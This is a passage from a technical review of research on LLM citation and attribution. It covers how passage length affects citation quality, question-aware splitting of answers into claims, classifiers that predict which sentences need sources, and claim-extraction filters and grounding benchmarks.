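Longer passages have an unfair advantage in such a test because each citation provides more evidence. Two citations to eight-sentence passages provide 16 sentences, while two citations to single sentences provide two. The researchers therefore compared only statements that cited similar amounts of text, grouped into ranges such as 4 to 7 or 16 to 31 sentences. The main comparison had 16 settings, one for each combination of four models and four ranges.

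A judge model, Qwen3-Next-80B, scored the citations. Precision was the share of cited passages that contained something relevant to the statement. Recall was 1 if the cited passages together fully supported the statement, 0.5 if they partly supported it and 0 otherwise. The F1 score combined precision and recall.

Citation quality peaked at passages of 4 to 8 sentences in 12 of the 16 settings, and at 16 or 32 sentences in the other four. The shortest passages never did best. The best size improved F1 over them by 2% to 97%, with a median of 40%. The paper describes this difference as the loss from citing single sentences, but the shortest passages were single sentences in only eight settings and were two or four sentences long in the rest. In the eight single-sentence settings, the gains were 22% to 80%, with a median of about 50%, based on the paper's figures.

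The correctness of the answers changed little when switching from single sentences to each model's best passage size, by between −2.3% and +4.4% across all statements.

Wang and colleagues suggest that short passages, like short units, lose context. In their example, the model answers correctly but cites a sentence that names Alberic III and misses the sentences that give the family relationship. A three-sentence passage would have included them all. Very long passages bring in irrelevant text. The best size depended on the task. When the 70-billion-parameter model cited 16 to 31 sentences, four-sentence passages were best for questions that combined facts from different places, while 16-sentence passages were best for summaries of government reports.

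### How much of the gain is real?

Some of the improvement may come from the scoring, because a passage counts as relevant if any part of it is relevant. Suppose a model cites eight neighbouring sentences that together fully support a statement, but only three of them are relevant. If the sentences are cited separately, precision is 3/8 and F1 is 0.55, but if the same text is cited as one passage, both are 1.

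The researchers reply that recall, which doesn't depend on where the boundaries fall, dropped at the longest passage size in 14 of the 16 settings. This is evidence against very long passages, but not against short ones. In seven settings, recall was highest with the shortest passages available, so the higher F1 for longer passages in those settings must have come from precision, which favours longer passages.

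The peak at 4 to 8 sentences is also less certain. A statement that cites 4 to 7 sentences in total can't cite an eight-sentence passage, so the study could not test longer passages for those statements. In nine of the 16 settings, the best size was the longest possible. The study therefore gives better evidence that single sentences score poorly than that quality declines beyond eight sentences.

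The main comparison also leaves out statements that cite just one sentence, where sentence-level citing should work best. A separate test partly addresses this gap. The researchers used half the queries to choose the best passage size for each type of task, then applied it to the other half without matching statements by the amount of text cited. F1 was 16% to 30% higher than with single sentences, though precision was measured in the same lenient way.

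The results may not carry over to real searches, which can miss the relevant page or return only a fragment, because the models always had the complete source document. Each model also wrote its answer and citations together, so changing the passages changed the answer too, and the study can't separate poor reasoning from poor citing. The judge model's F1 scores exactly matched the researchers' own on 81% of 200 statements, and a second judge model gave similar results at every passage size. The four models are weaker than today's best, but stronger models may not do better with single sentences, since in two of the four ranges the largest model gained the most from longer passages.

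### Easy to check or easy to attribute?

A well-chosen sentence is the easiest source for a reader to check, but these models often cited irrelevant ones. When they cited 8 to 15 single sentences for a statement, they averaged about nine, and the judge found only 30% to 39% of them relevant. Citing longer passages improved the models' scores but left the reader to find the relevant words.

The researchers noticed both problems when they labelled citations themselves. With passages of one or two sentences, they often had to read the surrounding text to judge a claim. They spent most of their effort finding the relevant part when passages had 16 or more sentences. They describe this as an impression and didn't measure how long checking took or how often it succeeded, so we can't tell from the study which length is best for readers.

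A system can use a different length for each purpose. It could have the model cite a paragraph and then highlight the sentence that best supports the claim. The reader would see where to look first and still have the context. A wrong highlight would do less harm than a wrong citation because the right sentence would probably be nearby.

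## Can the question show which parts of an answer need evidence?

Splitting S2 separates the tower's height from its completion date, but a system still has to decide whether to cite both. The user asked only for the height. Researchers at Adobe and the University of Maryland have tried using a model to pick out the facts in an answer that bear on the question.

Their first method split answers without looking at the question. Sancheti, Goswami and Srinivasan (2024), in *Post-Hoc Answer Attribution for Grounded and Trustworthy Long Document Comprehension*, looked in a single document for the sentences that support each sentence of a finished answer. Their system works in three steps:

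1. ChatGPT breaks each sentence of the answer into independent facts, which they call information units.
2. For each unit, an entailment model scores the document's sentences, and the system keeps the best one.
3. The system adds whichever other sentence raises the score most, and repeats this until no addition raises it by more than 0.3.

The third step finds support spread across several places. Testing every combination of sentences would take too long, since even 20 sentences have about a million (2<sup>20</sup>).

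On 136 questions put to search engines, this method reached an F1 of 0.46 when it could return only one sentence, below the 0.57 of BM25, a formula that ranks sentences by the words they share with the query. When each could return four sentences, BM25 fell to 0.37 and the new method rose to 0.50 because, unlike BM25, it could stop early. The same method scored 0.41 on whole sentences, so splitting accounted for part of this lead. On HAGRID, where each question comes with about three passages, splitting changed the F1 by less than 0.02 in either direction.

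Sancheti and colleagues read some of the splits and found that ChatGPT sometimes divided simple sentences too far or invented units. ChatGPT also received neither the question nor the document, so it had no basis for leaving anything out and would split a greeting into units just as it would a measurement.

### Letting the question choose the units

Ramu and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, added the question. They call their method coarse-grained decomposition, and it has four steps:

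1. Software labels the parts of speech in each sentence. If it finds only nouns, pronouns and articles, with at most one verb, the sentence stays whole. "Alex is an engineer" is an example.
2. For the other sentences, GPT-4 receives the question, the whole answer, a set of instructions and a worked example. It writes good and bad information units for each sentence, and the program keeps the good ones. A sentence with nothing to attribute gets an empty list.
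3. A retriever or a language model looks for evidence for each unit. A retriever ranks the document's sentences. A language model receives the 100 sentences that BM25 ranks highest and selects the ones that support the unit, or none.
4. If a retriever did the search, a greedy merge takes the best-scoring sentence for each unit, skips any sentence already on the list, and sorts the result by score.

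Good units are relevant to the question, make sense on their own and come from splitting the sentence at its conjunctions. Bad units duplicate other units, aren't statements, are irrelevant to the question, or repeat facts to introduce or summarize. Language models are poor at following instructions about what not to do, so Ramu and colleagues have GPT-4 write the bad units too and then discard them.

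Parts of this design conflict. GPT-4 has to return only units that the document can support, but it doesn't receive the document in step 2. Together, the good units must convey the same information as the answer, which is impossible if the model has left out irrelevant information. Simple sentences skip step 2, so they also skip its relevance test. For example, "The tower is a landmark" would go straight to the search, whatever the user had asked.

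The worked example also uses a loose standard of relevance. The question is where a Rita Ora music video was filmed, and the good units include the fact that Liam Payne performs the song. By that standard, the tower's completion date might well be relevant to a question about its height.

The merge also has a flaw when one sentence in the document is the best evidence for two units, because the second unit gets its next-best sentence instead. For example, if a single sentence stated both the tower's height and its completion date, the merge would assign that sentence to the unit about the height and a weaker one to the unit about the date.

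### Painting cast iron

Ramu and colleagues illustrate the method with a search engine's answer to the query "paint cast iron". The table shows how many units each way of splitting produced.

| Sentence of the answer | Atomic facts | Their prompt without the question | Their full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks if the user wants to know how to paint cast iron | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mentions a helpful wikiHow article with a step-by-step guide | 3 | 1 | 0 |
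| Advises cleaning the iron and removing rust or old paint | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Advises using an oil-based primer and paint | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Offers more information | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 5 | 4 |

The two atomic facts from the closing offer are "This is a question" and "The topic referenced is unclear." Searching for evidence for these would be pointless, and citing a source for them would make no sense.

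Most of the improvement comes from the instructions, which alone cut the number of units from 14 to five. Adding the question removed only one more, the unit about the wikiHow article. That removal is debatable because the sentence names the article that the advice comes from, so a reader who wants to check the advice would probably like a link there.

A second answer to the same query shows how the choice of unit affects the search for evidence. Its first sentence advises coating the iron with an oil-based primer to make the surface smooth and help the paint stick. One sentence in the document supports the advice and another supports the reason. MonoT5, a language model trained to rank passages, found neither when given the whole sentence. When given the advice and the reason as separate units, it found the sentence supporting the advice but matched the reason to a sentence about wiping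 the iron with a damp rag. GPT-4 found both supporting sentences either way, but when given the whole sentence it added a third that the annotators hadn't chosen.

The answer then adds that Amazon sells cast-iron paint. The full prompt kept this statement as a unit, though the annotated data contain no evidence for it. MonoT5 returned a line inviting readers to continue with the guide, while GPT-4 correctly returned nothing.

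### How much did the new units help?

Ramu and colleagues tested the method on two datasets, Verifiability and QASPER. Verifiability comes from the audit by Liu and colleagues, whose annotators copied out the sentences on each cited page that supported the search engine's statement. QASPER has 599 questions about research papers, with answers averaging 15 words. Ramu and colleagues excluded answer sentences that appeared word for word in the document from both datasets.

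The table's F1 scores for the retrievers, BM25 and MonoT5, cover only the top-ranked sentence, while GPT-4's cover everything it selected, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

| Data | Search method | Whole sentences | Atomic facts | Question-aware units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | BM25 | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Verifiability | MonoT5 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Verifiability | GPT-4 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
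| QASPER | BM25 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| QASPER | MonoT5 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| QASPER | GPT-4 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

The new units clearly beat atomic facts, but with retrievers they beat whole sentences by only 0.01 on 136 questions, which is too small a difference to mean much. On QASPER, the retrievers did slightly better with whole sentences. The gap between 0.27 and 0.60 is also partly due to BM25, which has few words to match when the query is a short fragment. With MonoT5, atomic facts scored 0.55.

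The gains with language models are more convincing, because all four that Ramu and colleagues tried did better with the new units on both datasets. But the gains may not come from using the question. On QASPER, atomic facts also beat whole sentences with all four models, which suggests that about half of GPT-4's gain there came from splitting alone. (Ramu and colleagues write that atomic facts performed poorly in every setting, but these scores are an exception.) On Verifiability, the new units lost their advantage over whole sentences with GPT-4 when Ramu and colleagues took the bad units out of the prompt. None of the F1 scores comes from a test that removed only the question.

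### 573 sentences without evidence

One count does isolate the effect of including the question. Ramu and colleagues report that 573 sentences in the Verifiability data require no attribution. With atomic splitting, the system still attributed 509 of them. With their own prompt, it attributed 491 when the question was left out and 473 when it was included. The full method therefore left only 100 of the 573 sentences (17%) unattributed, and the question accounted for just 18 of those.

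The paper may have misread the 573 sentences, so the method may not be as poor at finding what needs no source as this result suggests. Ramu and colleagues assume that the data include evidence only for parts of an answer that are relevant to the question, but Liu and colleagues collected the evidence under a different rule. Their annotators first removed any sentences that needed no citation, and the instructions told them to expect very few. Any sentence with a citation automatically counted as needing one. The annotators then copied out evidence only if a cited page fully or partly supported the sentence. When Sancheti and colleagues rebuilt the data for this task, they used only the cases of full support.

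A sentence can therefore lack evidence for several reasons:

- It is a greeting, a question or some other text that needs no source.
- It makes a claim, but the search engine gave no citation.
- It makes a claim and has a citation, but the cited page doesn't fully support it.

Liu and colleagues' annotation guide has an example of the second kind in an answer about recycling. One sentence states that recycling creates jobs and reduces the cost of managing waste. It has no citation, so nobody could copy out any evidence, but the guide still marks it as needing a source.

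Most of the 573 are probably claims of this sort. The test set has 136 questions, with an average of 2.75 answers per question and 3.57 sentences per answer, which makes about 1,335 sentences. Without the 573, about 762 remain. The test data that Liu and colleagues released contain 797 pairs of a statement and a citation that fully supports it. A statement with two such citations appears twice, so the 797 pairs could easily correspond to about 762 statements. The 573 would then be all the sentences without full support. In the original audit, almost every sentence needed a source, but the citations fully supported only 51.5% of them.

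This is an inference from averages, and none of these papers reports it. Someone could check it directly, because the full annotations record separately whether each statement needs a source and whether its citations support it.

If the inference is right, we can't judge how well the method works from the count of 473. A system that adds citations to a finished answer should look for evidence for an uncited claim about recycling, so many of the 473 attributions may have been worth attempting. The 100 sentences the method skipped could be filler, or they could include claims that needed a source.

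The same arithmetic casts doubt on Ramu and colleagues' explanation that precision rose because sentences that need no attribution were left out. A retriever that works on whole sentences returns a result for all 1,335. If the score covered them all, at most 762 results, or 57%, could be right, but they report 66% precision for BM25 on whole sentences. The score therefore probably excludes sentences without evidence, in which case skipping them couldn't have raised it. The small gain more likely came from better search queries.

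### Is relevance the right test?

Ramu and colleagues also asked three annotators to compare the new units with the atomic facts. Each annotator saw 120 examples, with the question, the answer and both sets of units. They preferred the new units in 80% of cases, and their agreement was fairly good (0.68 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But the researchers had given the annotators the same definitions of good and bad units that GPT-4 received, and atomic splitting was never designed to follow those definitions. The survey therefore shows that GPT-4 followed the definitions better than atomic splitting did. It doesn't show that readers want sources for only those units.

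When annotators preferred the atomic facts, the most common reason was confusion about which units were relevant to the question. In one case, the answer to a question about an actor in *O Brother, Where Art Thou?* began with introductory material. Ramu and colleagues count these choices as human error, but the choices could equally be a sign that relevance is hard to judge, even for people with written instructions.

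The more serious problem is that an irrelevant claim can be false. Suppose S2 gave the completion date as 1899. The user asked only about the height, so a strict relevance test would drop the date before the search began, and the system would never compare it with P3, where the date is 1889. The reader would see a citation for the height and could easily assume it covered the whole sentence.

Readers may also be less likely to catch a mistake in an aside. *The “exaptation” of linguistic implicit strategies* (Lombardi Vallauri, 2016) reviews experiments on how people process information that a sentence presents as background. In the best-known one, people had to say how many animals of each kind Moses took aboard the Ark. Nearly everyone answered "two" and didn't notice that the question should have named Noah. In a later version, people tended to notice the error when the sentence emphasized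 Moses and to miss it when the sentence emphasized the number of animals. An aside in a chatbot's answer is somewhat different, because it usually asserts its content openly, but someone who has asked for a height will probably still pay most attention to the height.

Some asides matter more than the answer itself. Suppose a person asks which primer to use on an old radiator, and the reply adds that sanding off the old paint indoors is safe. That remark could do more harm than a poor choice of primer, since old paint may contain lead. But a test based on relevance to the question would give the remark lower priority for a source than the name of the primer.

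SAFE, a method for checking long answers, uses a relevance filter to decide whether each claim is relevant enough to check. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, examined this filter closely and found that it unexpectedly removed verifiable claims.

These objections apply mainly to using relevance to decide what to check. Relevance makes more sense for deciding which citations to display, because the user has shown an interest in the relevant facts. Ramu and colleagues' method can't use relevance for display alone. GPT-4 discards the units it judges irrelevant before any search, so they get neither a citation nor a check.

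Later work has taken other approaches. For *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, annotators removed phrases such as "The video shows" but kept every remaining fact, an average of 25.6 per response, and gave each one its own evidence. *LAQuer* (2025) lets the reader choose by highlighting words in the answer. The system rewrites them as a sentence that stands alone, adding context from elsewhere in the answer if necessary, and then looks for that sentence's source. A reader could highlight "1889" and get only P3, but would have to suspect the date first.

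### Splitting and attributing in one step

Besides its use in filtering, the question helps a system interpret short answers, many of which make no sense without it. The system can't find evidence for a claim it can't interpret. *Decomposition-Enhanced Training for Post-Hoc Attributions in Language Models* (Balasubramaniam, Basu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about whether the directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The answer, "Yes, both were American," names neither man, so a search for that sentence would find little evidence. With the question, a model can split the answer into two units, one stating that Derrickson is American and one that Wood was, and find a sentence to support each.

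Balasubramaniam and colleagues argue that attribution often requires reasoning rather than search, because the model has to work out which facts the answer rests on, including facts the answer never states. They have the model split the answer into units and attribute them in a single response, so that it reads the documents while deciding on the units.

They first tested this with two prompts for GPT-4.1 mini. One asked it to reason step by step and select evidence directly. The other asked it to reason, split the answer into units and then select one sentence as evidence for each unit. The scores are F1 against the evidence that the datasets provide.

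| Dataset | Direct attribution | Splitting first |
|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 0.696 | 0.802 |
| HotpotQA | 0.608 | 0.751 |
| QASPER | 0.491 | 0.478 |
| Verifiability | 0.272 | 0.402 |

MuSiQue and HotpotQA consist of questions that require combining facts from different documents, as in the example of the two directors. Splitting first helped on both, and on Verifiability, whose answers are longer, but not on QASPER. Balasubramaniam and colleagues attribute the gains solely to splitting, but the prompts differ in other ways. Only the splitting prompt includes an example and an instruction to restore missing names so that each unit is easy to find in the documents. Some of the gain may come from that instruction.

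### Training a small model to do it

They then trained two small open models, versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters. They collected about 90,000 examples from five datasets that already included the correct evidence, and lengthened the short documents with new text to make the evidence harder to find. A model then wrote out the reasoning that links each unit of an answer to its evidence.

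Training had two stages. In the first, the small models learned to imitate these examples. In the second, they practised by reinforcement learning, a method in which a model produces its own attempts and a program rewards the better ones. The program rewarded them for using the right format, for copying sentences that really appear in the document, and for choosing the correct sentences. Apart from some credit for near matches, the last reward was

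reward = *m* / ((1 − α) × *p* + α × *g*),

where *p* is the number of sentences the model cites, *g* is the number it should have cited, and *m* is the number that match. The value of α sets how the reward balances missing evidence against unnecessary evidence. At 0.5 the reward is the ordinary F1. Balasubramaniam and colleagues chose 0.75, which makes missing evidence more costly.

Suppose the correct evidence is two sentences. With α at 0.75, a model that cites only one of them earns a reward of 1 / (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 2), or 0.57. A model that cites both, plus one it didn't need, earns 2 / (0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 2), or 0.89. With α at 0.5, the rewards would be 0.67 and 0.80. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the higher α raised average recall from 0.554 to 0.621 and lowered precision from 0.707 to 0.669. A developer can therefore adjust the balance between missing and redundant evidence in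 training, although the right balance depends on what readers prefer.

After imitation training alone, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged an F1 of 0.404 over the four datasets, about the same as before training. Reinforcement learning raised this to 0.642. With the prompt that splits first, GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.608 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.501.

This comparison favours the trained model, which was trained on other examples from the same four datasets and so could learn what their annotators tended to select. A model that chose a different but equally good sentence got no credit. Balasubramaniam and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 judge whether the citations supported the answers, and added two collections of summaries that weren't among the five training datasets. Across all six datasets, the trained model scored 0.712 for individual citations and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.819. For how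 well the citations together supported the answer, the trained model scored 0.721 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.692. Claude Sonnet 4 was ahead on both measures on the two collections of summaries. The training evidently helps a small model a great deal, but the trained model's higher F1 doesn't show that it attributes better than larger models in general.

### What happens to claims without support?

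The instructions for splitting still exclude units that aren't meaningful to the question, and they also require every unit to have support in a single sentence of the documents. This makes the units easy to cite, but it removes claims without such support, which are the ones a reader most needs to know about.

In the Eiffel Tower answer, a model that followed these instructions would keep the height and match it to P1 or P2. It would probably drop the completion date, which isn't needed to answer the question. It would have to drop S3, because no passage mentions France. From S4, it could keep the height but not the assumption of 3 metres per storey, even though the user asked about storeys and the answer depends on that figure. The date, the capital of France and the height of a storey would all be uncited, and the reader couldn't tell that only the date has a source.

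The test doesn't reward this kind of selection either. The judge may award an uncited part of an answer full marks for support only if it contains no factual information, so leaving S3 uncited because nobody asked about it would score zero. The instructions therefore select units by relevance to the question, while the judge applies a rule much closer to Liu and colleagues', under which every factual statement needs a source.

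## Can a classifier tell which sentences need a source?

Ramu and colleagues used the question to choose what to attribute. Other researchers decide mainly from the sentence itself, sometimes also using the surrounding sentences. Some train a classifier to predict where human writers put citations, while others have a language model pick out checkable statements. The two methods often agree, but not on sentences such as S3, and both can miss claims that a reader would want sourced.

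### Predicting what Wikipedia's editors cite

Redi, Morgan and colleagues (2019), in *Citation Needed*, began by working out why editors cite. They condensed the citation guidelines of the English, French and Italian Wikipedias into 28 rules. They then showed 36 editors articles without their citation markers and asked which of the highlighted sentences needed a citation, and why. From the guidelines and the answers they drew up 13 reasons:

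| Reasons to cite | Reasons not to cite |
|---|---|
| Direct quotation or close paraphrase | Common knowledge |
| Statistics or data | In the article's opening section, with a source further down |
| Surprising or controversial claim | Plot of the book or film that the article is about |
| Someone's opinion | Already cited elsewhere in the paragraph or article |
| Someone's private life | Other |
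| Technical or scientific claim | |
| Historical or general fact that isn't common knowledge | |
| Other | |

Two of the reasons not to cite are about layout. For example, a sentence in the opening section may need a source as much as any other, but its source appears later.

To train the classifier, Redi and colleagues took 10,000 sentences with citations and 10,000 without from Featured Articles, which Wikipedia's editors rate as its best. The uncited sentences came only from paragraphs with no citations. The classifier, a recurrent neural network, read each sentence word by word and also received the section the sentence came from. After training on half the data, it scored an F1 of 0.904 on Featured Articles.

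The words most associated with citations were verbs that report what people said or thought, such as "say", "underline", "claim" and "believe". But these cues were weak. In Featured Articles, the strongest had a correlation of 0.107 with having a citation, compared with −0.621 for being in the opening section. Some of the classifier's success therefore probably comes from a layout convention that chat answers don't have. The classifier also failed outside Wikipedia. When given sentences from political debates, it tended to label them all as needing no citation, including claims that fact-checkers wanted to verify.

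Individual editors scored 0.766 on sentences from Featured Articles, well below the classifier. They recognised nearly all the sentences that had citations, but they also asked for citations on many that had none. Redi and colleagues suggest that editors become cautious when they judge an unfamiliar article quickly, whereas the classifier learned from decisions that many editors had discussed. That may be right, but the test counts an answer as correct only if it matches the published article, so an editor who spotted a sentence that really lacked a needed source would have been marked wrong.

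The researchers also trained a version of the classifier to predict why a sentence needs a citation, using about 4,000 sentences labelled by crowdworkers. It did fairly well on historical facts (0.61) and scientific claims (0.59), but scored only 0.04 on controversial claims, for which Wikipedia's policy most clearly requires a source.

### A million sentences from scientific papers

In *CITEWORTH*, Wright and Augenstein (2021) built a much larger dataset from scientific papers. It has 1,181,793 sentences from ten fields, and 32% of them originally had a citation.

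Removing the citations without leaving clues was difficult. If a program deletes the citation from "This was shown by the work of Author et al.", the broken sentence shows that something was removed. The researchers therefore kept only paragraphs in which every citation came at the end of a sentence, in brackets, and discarded paragraphs with leftover phrases such as a final "see" or "by". An annotator who read 1,000 of the resulting sentences found signs of a deleted citation in 1.9%.

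They then tested whether neighbouring sentences help. Longformer, a language model designed for long texts, scored an F1 of 0.621 when given one sentence at a time and 0.675 when given the whole paragraph. With the paragraph, it found 77% of the sentences that had citations, but 40% of the sentences it flagged had no citation.

The improvement has at least two possible explanations. The surrounding text can show what a sentence is about, which helps a model judge whether it needs a source. It can also show where an author is likely to put the citation marker, for example once at the end of several sentences about the same study. The experiment doesn't separate these effects. Only the first would help a chat system decide what needs a source, although the second could help it imitate human citation style.

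### What does a missing citation mean?

In both datasets, a citation shows that someone thought a source was worthwhile, but a missing citation is ambiguous. The sentence may not have needed one, a nearby citation may cover it, or the author may have neglected to add one. A classifier trained on these labels learns to treat all three cases alike.

In one of Wright and Augenstein's example paragraphs, one sentence says that wood frogs are common in much of North America, and another says that they breed over a few nights in late winter to early spring. Neither has a citation, so both count as not needing one. The next sentence, about a die-off of frogs in Arkansas, does have a citation. A herpetologist might consider the breeding season common knowledge, but most readers of a chatbot's answer wouldn't know it.

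The positive labels don't reliably measure need either. Redi and colleagues describe research by Forte and colleagues, which found that Wikipedia editors add citations mainly to protect text they expect someone else to remove. To get a more direct sign of need, Redi and colleagues also trained a classifier on sentences that editors had tagged "citation needed". This improves the positive examples, but the negative examples are still sentences without a citation or a tag.

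Wright and Augenstein tried to correct for neglect with a method called positive-unlabelled learning, which treats uncited sentences as unlabelled instead of negative. Let *p* be the chance that a certain kind of sentence has a citation, and let *c* be the share of sentences needing a citation that actually get one. If authors neglect citations at random, the chance that such a sentence needs one is *p*/*c*. Among those without a citation, the share that need one is

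(*p*/*c* − *p*) / (1 − *p*).

Suppose 60% of sentences of this kind have citations and authors supply 80% of the citations they should. Then 75% of these sentences need a citation, and so do 37.5% of the uncited ones (0.15/0.40). The method first trains a classifier to estimate *p*. It then trains a second classifier, using each uncited sentence twice, once as a positive example and once as a negative one, with weights based on this estimate.

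With SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific text, the correction raised the share of cited sentences that were flagged from 68% to 82%, but the share of flagged sentences that had citations fell from 57% to 49%. Some of the extra flags may be correct, but the test uses the same labels, so it counts every flag on an uncited sentence as a mistake. The assumption that authors omit citations at random is also doubtful, because they probably omit them most often for facts that everyone in their field knows, such as when wood frogs breed.

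### Selecting claims that someone could check

The other approach avoids these labels and checks whether evidence could show a statement to be true or false. VeriScore, the method by Song and colleagues, extracts claims that describe an event or a state, with details such as time and place. It leaves out advice, fiction and subjective opinion. A language model is given each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so that it can replace pronouns with names.

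Many sentences mix fact and opinion, such as the statement that Longwood House is one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world. SAFE, the rival method, split this statement into four claims, including "Longwood House is a place." By VeriScore's definition, a checker should check whether the house is a Napoleonic museum but not whether it is among the best.

Three human raters compared the two methods' lists of claims from 120 texts. They were asked to choose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content. They preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 judgements, and 19 of those preferences were marginal. However, Song and colleagues left out SAFE's relevance filter to save time and money, so the test doesn't show how the complete method would have done.

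VeriScore also distinguished well between kinds of writing. It found an average of 0.03 claims per sentence in made-up stories, 0.92 in responses to prompts that users had given ChatGPT, and 2.08 in biographies.

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, present a more elaborate method called Claimify. A language model receives the question, a sentence from the answer and some of the surrounding text, and then does one of three things:

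- **Marks the sentence as having no verifiable claim.** One example advises travellers to walk, cycle or use public transport instead of renting a car.
- **Rewrites the sentence to keep only the verifiable part.** One sentence describes a neutron star spinning at "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second. The rewritten version keeps the number and drops "mind blowing".
- **Keeps the sentence whole.** S2 in the Eiffel Tower answer would qualify, since both the height and the date are checkable.

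Claimify then tests the remaining sentences for ambiguity. One reports CNN's view that solar power is among the best potential answers to the climate crisis, and adds that solar could dominate the US grid within ten years. It is unclear whether the forecast is CNN's or the writer's. Claimify discards such a sentence entirely, even if part of it is clear. This avoids checking the wrong claim, but it is a poor rule for citations, because a link to CNN's article would let the reader see whose forecast it was.

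In the last step, the model splits each sentence into claims and puts any context it has added in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]."

### How many claims do the filters miss?

To test the filters, three annotators labelled 6,490 sentences from 396 Microsoft Copilot answers by whether they contained a factual claim. About 63% did. In the final round, agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.72, and 0.86 for sentences where both annotators were confident.

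Metropolitansky and Larson report error rates for each method. The table converts these rates into mistakes per 100 typical sentences, of which 63 contain a claim and 37 don't.

| Method | Sentences with a claim that it misses | Sentences without a claim that it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 4 | 4 |
| VeriScore | 20 | 1 |
| SAFE | 0.3 | 35 |

VeriScore is very good at leaving out opinions and advice, but it also leaves out nearly a third of the sentences that contain facts. These omissions barely showed up in its own human evaluation. SAFE has the opposite problem. It includes sentences without factual claims because its prompt has no instructions for them.

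Claimify has the best balance, but the test favors it because the labels reflect its designers' own idea of a factual claim. One of its two designers was an annotator and settled most of the disagreements. All the methods ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and current models may follow the instructions more closely.

A sentence that passes the filter may still have no available source. Song and colleagues asked people to check 320 of VeriScore's claims against Google search results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 3%, and were inconclusive for the other 42%. One unsupported claim was that Japanese people had encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. This is clearly a factual claim, but the search results never mentioned stuffed tigers and the era together.

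### Filters in products and benchmarks

Google Cloud's commercial grounding service uses a similar filter. For each sentence, it returns a true-or-false field called "grounding check required". According to Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for programmers, false means that the service did not check the sentence and should return no citations for it. Neither page explains how the service decides which sentences to check, and the only example given of a sentence that needs no check is "Here is what I found."

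The field helps a developer distinguish two kinds of uncited sentence that would look the same from their citations alone. In Google Cloud's sample output, a sentence that wrongly names Brad Pitt as a star of *Titanic* has no citations, but the field is true. The service checked the sentence and found no passage that supported all of it. "Here is what I found." also has no citations, but the field is false.

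The service treats each sentence as one claim, so the field can't exempt only part of a sentence. If a sentence opened with "Great question" and then gave the tower's height, the service would have to check all of it or none.

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Google DeepMind, tests whether models' answers keep to a supplied document. Two of its three judge models use a prompt that has them label each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or "no_rad". The last label is for sentences that need no factual attribution, such as opinions, greetings, questions and disclaimers, and the prompt gives "Enjoy your fruit!" as an example. A response passes only if every claim is supported or needs no support.

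The exemption can have a large effect on the score, because one greeting wrongly labelled as needing a source could fail a whole response, and one wrongly exempted claim could let a bad one pass. Jacovi and colleagues measured only the overall verdicts, so their results don't show how many errors came from the "no_rad" label. With this prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 56% of the responses that people had judged ungrounded, and GPT-4o passed 32%.

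*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) keeps the rule that some claims don't require grounding, but uses newer judges and a slightly different prompt. Its reported precision and recall imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash passed about 51% of the ungrounded responses in another set of 320, and GPT-5 about 32%, so newer models alone evidently didn't solve the problem.

### Checkable is not the same as needing a citation

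The next table applies each approach to the Eiffel Tower answer. The entries are predictions based on the published rules and training data, not results from running the systems.

| Sentence | Would human writers cite it? | Does Claimify's rule select it? | Does FACTS Grounding require support? |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1: restates the question | No | Probably not | Probably, and the user's message provides it |
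| S2: height and completion date | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| S3: Paris is the capital | Probably not | Yes | Yes, unless the judge treats it as trivial |
| S4: about 110 storeys | Unclear | Probably | Yes |
| S5: offers more help | No | No | No |

S3 is easy to check, so Claimify's rule selects it, but few writers would cite a source for it. The selection fits Claimify's purpose, which is fact-checking. Metropolitansky and Larson told their annotators to ignore whether a sentence was relevant to the question or already had a citation. They also chose not to rank claims by how much they deserve checking, because they consider that judgement subjective. A system that decides what to cite has to make that judgement, because whether a sentence needs a source depends partly on what the reader knows and what is at stake.

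FACTS Grounding handles S3 differently. It instructs the judge, in its prompt, not to use knowledge from outside the document "unless it is truly trivial", so a judge might accept that Paris is the capital of France without finding it in the document. This is a version of the common-knowledge exemption, but the judge has to decide what counts as trivial.

A sentence can also need a citation even if these filters would not count it as checkable. VeriScore and Claimify both exclude advice, so applying their rules strictly would leave out the instructions in the cast-iron answer, and even a warning not to mix a medicine with alcohol. A reader might well want a source for both.

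Forecasts raise a similar problem. When Claimify shortened a sentence about threatened organisms, it kept the causes, such as logging and mining, but dropped the warning that some may not survive much longer without conservation. Nobody can verify that warning today, but a reader could check whether a biologist made it and on what grounds.

These cases suggest that a citing system should also check whether advice, opinions and forecasts come from a source. Wikipedia's editors already do this for opinions, which is why "someone's opinion" is on the list of reasons to cite. A citation can show who considers a museum among the best in the world, but can't prove they're right.

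### What do the mistakes cost the reader?

Small error rates add up when the filter runs first. The Copilot answers averaged about 16 sentences, of which about ten contained a claim. If Claimify selects each of these ten 93.9% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will select all ten in only 53% of answers (0.939<sup>10</sup>). For VeriScore, which selects them 67.8% of the time, the figure is 2%. VeriScore's strict selection is useful for scoring a model's accuracy, because selecting an opinion can unfairly lower the score. It is much less suitable for deciding which claims a live system should check.

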